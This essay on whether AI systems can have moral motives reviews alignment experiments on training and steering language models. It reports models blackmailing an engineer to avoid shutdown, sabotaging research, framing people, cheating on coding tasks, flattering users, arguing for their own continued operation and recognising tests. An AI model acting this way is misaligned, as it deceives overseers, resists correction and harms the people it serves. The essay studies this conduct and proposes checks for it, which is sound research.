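People can decide whether the norm behind the answer is justified without knowing what makes the system follow it. Patients need to make plans, and people who respect them don't want them deceived. This motive gives people a reason both to have a norm of honesty in the hospital and to want the system to follow it. The hospital can likewise justify a rule that its lifts stay still while the doors are open without considering whether lifts have motives.

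A system could therefore follow a well-grounded norm without having any of the motives that ground it. Conversely, a system that acted only on something like sympathy might break the norm by telling Walter that he was getting better.

The second question still matters, because nobody can train a system on every case it will meet. The finder who returns a wallet only because the neighbours are watching may keep it at night, and people would like to know whether a system is like him. The question also matters for justifying the norm to the system. If nothing the system values gives it a reason to be honest, people can still make it comply, as they can with Hume's monster, but they can't justify honesty to it. People might owe a justification to a system with aims of its own, though they don't owe one to a machine such as a lift.

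### How training shapes conduct

The hospital's system would probably be a language model, a program that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing by adjusting the numbers inside it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a model probably predicts better if it represents people's feelings, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to answer as an assistant. The researchers compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's book.

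In this second stage, developers can give the model examples of good answers and adjust it to make such answers more likely. The resulting conduct resembles imitation or habit, which Lumer's groups of motives don't include. A child who says "thank you" because everyone else at the table says it may be neither grateful nor seeking a reward.

Developers can also have people or another program rate the model's answers, and then make highly rated answers more likely. This resembles an upbringing by praise and punishment, so the nearest motives are the wish for social rewards and the fear of punishment, which Lumer puts under rational cooperation. But a child who works for praise wants the praise, whereas ratings change the model whether or not anything in it amounts to wanting high ratings.

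A third method uses written principles and the reasons for them. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, say that it describes the model's character, values and aims, and goes far beyond a list of permitted and forbidden acts. If a model applied one of the principles to a case and the result determined what it did, its conduct would resemble acting from a sense of duty. If the reasons given for the principles mostly concerned the people affected, the method would be more like Hoffman's induction, and the conduct might be closer to sympathy. However, induction relies on distress that the child already feels, and nobody knows whether a model has anything comparable.

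### Training on good conduct and on the reasons for it

In 2025 Anthropic published tests using a fictional scenario, in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train its models not to do this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

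| Further training | Misconduct (per cent of trials) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation | 15 |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also discusses its ethics and values | About 3 |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | About 1 |

The examples in the second row all showed the right conduct, but they helped much less than examples that also gave reasons. The advice in the last row worked as well as the best of the other sets with only one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The researchers had a Claude model rewrite each answer in this set to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

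Training on cases close to the test also improved behaviour less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

These results recall the studies of children, in which giving a reason seemed to have a more lasting effect than making a threat. But by "reasons" Kutasov and colleagues mean explanations that the model writes for the user, which may not be what produces its conduct. They say they don't fully understand why their methods work. The model may have come to act on the reasons, or thoughtful answers may lead it to write the part of a more decent character, as an author keeps a hero in character from one chapter to the next.

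Some of their evidence favours the second explanation. They think the model relied on what it had learned from fiction about how AI systems behave where training left gaps. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A person who feels sympathy for strangers wouldn't stop feeling it because someone called her by the wrong name.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories that described the thoughts and acts of admirable AI characters. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on a large enough set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they hadn't merely learned to recite it. But the trained models gave somewhat different answers to "What does Claude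 think?" and "What do you think?"

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied the effect of reasons on a small scale, using a rule unrelated to morality. They trained a small model to put its answers to maths problems in a box, then asked it for other things, such as ideas for presents. The table shows how often it boxed these answers too.

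| What the maths examples contained | Other answers in a box (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A boxed answer | 10.3 |
| A boxed answer, after a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5 |
| A boxed answer, after a sentence saying that the question came from a larger set of problems | 62.5 |

The researchers use the sentence about boxing as a minimal stand-in for a reason, but it only states the rule, just as "I never take other people's things" gives nobody a reason not to steal. The last row is more surprising because its sentence doesn't mention boxes at all, and the researchers have no explanation for the result. So when extra sentences improve a model's conduct, the reasons in them may be only part of the cause.

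Richer explanations also had an effect, including on unwelcome conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy trained one set of small models to show concern for animals and another to argue for their own continued operation. In both sets, the traits were stronger when the training answers gave full reasons for them than when they gave ordinary practical ones. In one test, a user asked a help-desk model several times for a short note about moving some accounts. The model recommended keeping itself available during the move and cited the experience it had gathered. Such training can evidently strengthen any trait it gives reasons for, just as the sense of duty supports honesty in Norton and lying in Sutton.

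Training can also change more than developers intend. De la Fuente and Conmy cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task changed conduct unexpectedly broadly. The advice to users in Anthropic's experiment also had a broad effect, though a welcome one, because it changed what the model did when it was itself under pressure. Such broad changes suggest that the model has learned something more general than a list of answers. They don't show that it has acquired a motive, let alone a good one, because a general style or a consistent character could also spread from one task to others.

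Trained conduct does not always last. Training in a philosophy of impermanence had made the model De la Fuente and Conmy studied less likely to harm people to preserve itself. Further training on harmless material could erase this improvement without making the model less capable, though the improvement lasted better when the original training included some of the model's own ordinary answers. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement in their own model survived further training, but that training also rewarded harmless conduct, so it was a mild test.

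Neither result shows whether a motive would meet the stability condition, which requires it to survive any further true information. Someone who loses his compassion after a stroke hasn't learned anything that counts against compassion. To test this, researchers would have to give the model new facts without directly changing the numbers inside it.

### Looking inside the model

People often rate language models' replies as highly empathetic. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) points out that such replies might come from a representation of the user's feelings or just from the usual wording of kind messages. Researchers can investigate this by recording and changing what happens inside a model.

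Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "loving". They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and identified the pattern that distinguished each emotion from the rest. The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, they changed when a user's reported dose of a painkiller went from safe to dangerous in an otherwise identical sentence. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* also controls for emotion words, by using only texts that contain none.

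The researchers then used a method they call steering, which strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while the model took a blackmail test. The model played Alex, an AI that learns from company emails that a manager is about to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72 per cent, and weakening the "calm" pattern raised it to 66 per cent. The opposite changes reduced it to zero.

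The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. So these patterns affect conduct rather than only recording emotional language. Affecting conduct is one thing motives do, though desperation here is closer to fear for oneself than to concern for anyone else.

The "loving" pattern seems in one respect a better candidate for sympathy, since it was active when users described a dead dog or an eviction. However, strengthening it made the model more inclined to flatter people. One user claimed to paint disasters before they happened and was frightened by it. The unsteered model politely explained how easily people remember coincidences, and suggested sealing a dated painting and waiting to see whether it came true. With "loving" strengthened, the model told the user to treat the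 paintings as a gift, whereas a friend who felt sympathy would worry about the delusion.

Sympathy also requires distinguishing one's own feelings from the other person's. The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but it uses the same representations for a conversation between any two people, and the researchers found none specific to the assistant. Tracking emotions in this way doesn't require sympathy, since a novelist can keep track of what a nurse and her patient feel, and make the nurse act on it, without feeling sorry for anyone.

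Other researchers have looked more directly at kind or cruel conduct.

- *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies internal features that go with altruistic choices and shows that changing them changes the choices. How these features interact with the rest of the model remains largely unknown.
- *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) counts a choice as empathetic if the model recognises distress and helps at some cost to its task. Steering succeeded in 62 to 94 per cent of attempts, depending on which of three small models the researchers used. The model with the highest figure broke down when they steered it away from empathy.
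- *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports that one kind of steering lowered a model's score for caring about others from 5 to 4 but left its ability to read their emotions intact. Psychopaths may show the same split. The scores come from a questionnaire, though, with only five trials for each condition.
- *Social Priors* (2026) compares versions of one model after prosocial and antisocial training. The versions differed on all six emotions that the researchers measured, and strong steering with these emotions changed how much the model transferred to others. But the researchers concluded that this didn't explain why the training had worked.

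The last result gives a reason for caution about all such experiments. If strengthening a pattern makes a model more generous, the pattern can cause generosity, but something else may cause it when nobody interferes. Similarly, brandy might make a man generous, but he may also be generous when sober, for a different reason.

Much simpler programs allow a clearer comparison. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated agents that try to keep an internal state, like hunger, within healthy limits. Some agents could only observe a partner's state, while others also got worse themselves when a partner was in distress. Only the agents whose own state was affected began to help their partners.

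This shows how another's distress can cause an agent to help, but the cause resembles the discomfort of a person who can't bear the sight of tears, because the agent improves its own state by improving its partner's. One could repeat Batson's test by letting the simulated agents cut the connection between their partner's state and their own. If they cut it and stopped helping, they would have been helping for their own relief.

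Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a cooperative game between a frog and a toad, in which a loss of energy stands for distress. Under some conditions, a network responded similarly to its own character's distress and to the other's. Wyrick calls the result empathy-like and hopes it could give AI systems their own motive to behave ethically. But a pattern that doesn't distinguish one's own distress from another's is closer to emotional contagion than to sympathy, and could equally make the network save its own character first.

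### Whether sympathy and respect require feeling

Sympathy is an emotion, so if emotions are experiences, a system without experiences can't have sympathy, however helpful it is. None of the experiments shows that an AI system is sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that theirs don't imply it.

Respect is harder to judge. Kant's respect for the law includes a painful blow to self-love, so a system that can't feel pain couldn't have it. But the woman who looks away from her friend's diary can show respect without feeling anything in particular. If respect is a readiness to leave certain matters to the person they belong to, a system might have it without feeling anything.

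Functional accounts define emotions by what they do, so a system can have an emotion without experiencing it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept such an account but deny that Claude's emotion-like patterns meet it. They think an emotion interprets a situation and then reorganises how someone deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They say that Claude's patterns alter what it writes next, as anything else in the conversation might, but don't reorganise how it works. They would change their minds if a system's emotion-like states produced lasting changes of this kind. They add that this wouldn't require a body, since a crowd can be afraid collectively.

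Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and found no good evidence of one. They note that a model can access what it represented earlier in a conversation, which might serve some of the same functions. In any case, Goldenberg and Gross's standard applies to emotions, and not every motive is one. A wish that a stranger not suffer could move someone to help even if it didn't narrow his attention or speed up his decisions.

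Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, asks what it would take for an emotion to belong to an agent and not just occur in a system. According to Zare, the system would need something like a body whose condition it has to regulate, so that things can go well or badly for it; enough continuity for past episodes to affect later ones; and a view of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Zare also compares the emotion patterns with standards that other philosophers have proposed for beliefs. The evidence that the patterns affect behaviour is good. But emotions, unlike beliefs, can only be appropriate or inappropriate to their situation, not true or false, and the experiments provide no standard for judging whether they are appropriate.

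Zare's conditions may be too strict for a single act of sympathy, because a man who has lost his memory can still feel sorry for someone who falls in front of him. The conditions are more plausible as requirements for relying on a system's sympathy from one day to the next.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without sentience could have a sense of justice. John Rawls defined a sense of justice as the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice and to act *from* them, "and not merely in accordance with" them. Understanding and applying principles are intellectual abilities, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's models already show a good deal of both. Acting from principles seems to require the right kind of motive, so it might seem to require feeling too.

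They reply by asking why Rawls needed the distinction. He wanted to exclude citizens who keep the principles only while it suits them and would defect when the balance of power changed. The authors say the problem with such citizens is that nobody can rely on them, whatever they feel. On this view, a system that kept the principles in every kind of circumstance, including those where it would gain by defecting, would have what Rawls was looking for. They don't claim that any current system does this. They also think it unfair to demand proof of an AI system's motives when, as Kant said, people can't be certain even of their own.

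This is a good account of what citizens need from one another, but reliability doesn't show that someone has a motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that a separate program which checks a system's plans and blocks the bad ones could play the part that feeling plays in people. But such a program could make the system reliable without giving it a motive, just as a locked door keeps a burglar out without changing what he wants. Even without such a program, the conscientious doctors in Sutton are as reliable as those in Norton, but they reliably lie. People also have some evidence about one another that they lack about machines, since each has felt sympathy and knows that others have similar bodies and upbringings.

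A sense of justice wouldn't ground norms anyway. A desire to act from principles of justice belongs to someone who already accepts those principles, so it is a motive that comes from moral judgement, and using it to justify them would be circular. The authors' remarks on caring for others are more relevant. They argue that a lasting disposition to give weight to other people's good, for its own sake, could do in a machine what affection does in human beings. If the disposition didn't depend on a norm, it would be close to sympathy in everything except feeling, and it could give the system a reason to adopt norms that protect people.

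Whether to call this disposition sympathy depends partly on how one uses the word. The most important question for Walter would be whether the system's concern for him extended beyond the cases its developers had thought of. Whether the system felt anything might matter a great deal in deciding what people owe it in return.

### Giving a system a stake in cooperation

Developers might instead rely on the interest in cooperation, which doesn't require anyone to care about anyone else. But a system can have this interest only if it has something to gain. Rawls thought that people who cared only about being fair "would have no ends of their own" to advance by cooperating. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that developers could build systems with such ends, and that these ends needn't involve pleasure. A system might aim to improve its abilities, to learn as much as it can or to help the needy.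 If it needed people's trust to achieve these aims, it would have a reason to want a norm of honest dealing.

The authors don't recommend building such systems, and say that governments and companies should decide deliberately whether to move towards them. One reason for caution is that the same ends can also give a system a reason to cheat. In some of Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned in writing that it couldn't serve them if someone shut it down, and concluded that it should use blackmail. After training on the advice to users, it wrote instead that having such a goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it".

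An interest in cooperation also depends on expecting future exchanges. Ana sends her honey partly for the sake of later swaps. A system that stops at the end of a conversation has no later swaps to lose, unless it cares about what other copies of itself can achieve. Developers could bring it closer to meeting Zare's condition of continuity by giving it a lasting memory and a reputation, but it would then have more to protect from anyone who wanted to replace it.

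If the system became very capable, it might turn into Hume's sensible knave, and be better than any human at telling when it could break a rule undetected. It might even stop needing people. They could then be like the creatures Hume imagined, too weak for justice to protect them, and would be treated well only if the system had some other motive for it.

### Checks on a system's motives

Researchers could use these checks on the hospital's system.

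1. **Change what honesty costs.** They could see whether the system still tells the truth when a lie would serve its goal and nobody seems to be watching. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest simulating votes in which the system belongs now to the majority and now to the minority. This could expose a system that complies only while it pays, but it couldn't distinguish respect from a strong habit. It also fails if the system recognises the test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one recognised the blackmail story as a test too often ever to blackmail anyone.

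2. **Change the rule and the harm separately.** As in Turiel's test with children, researchers could tell the system that the hospital permits comforting lies, or describe a patient who has asked not to know. This could show whether its conduct depends on the rule, the patient's feelings or the patient's wishes. It couldn't show that the system cares about any of them, since it has read a great deal by people who do.

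3. **Ask for its reasons and see whether they predict its conduct.** *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain some of its behaviour could also explain, with high accuracy, other behaviour that it was learning at the same time from examples without explanations. But a correct prediction needn't mean that the stated reason did the work. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to follow its own stated rules made it easier to predict even for someone who hadn't seen the rules. The researchers suspect that it may also have failed to follow them on some new questions.

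4. **Interfere with how it represents the patient's distress.** If weakening this representation made the system less helpful and strengthening it made the system more so, the representation would be a cause of help. Researchers would still have to show that it causes help in ordinary use. They also couldn't tell from this whether the system felt anything.

5. **Give it an easy way out.** As in Batson's experiments, researchers could let the system hand an upset patient over to someone who can't help. If it stayed, that would count against the idea that it helps only to end some unwelcome state of its own. It might also stay because its training had rewarded finishing tasks.

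6. **Train it on something unrelated and repeat the other checks.** This could show how easily a routine update would remove the conduct that the hospital relies on. It couldn't show that conduct which survives is good, because a stubborn bad habit would survive as well.
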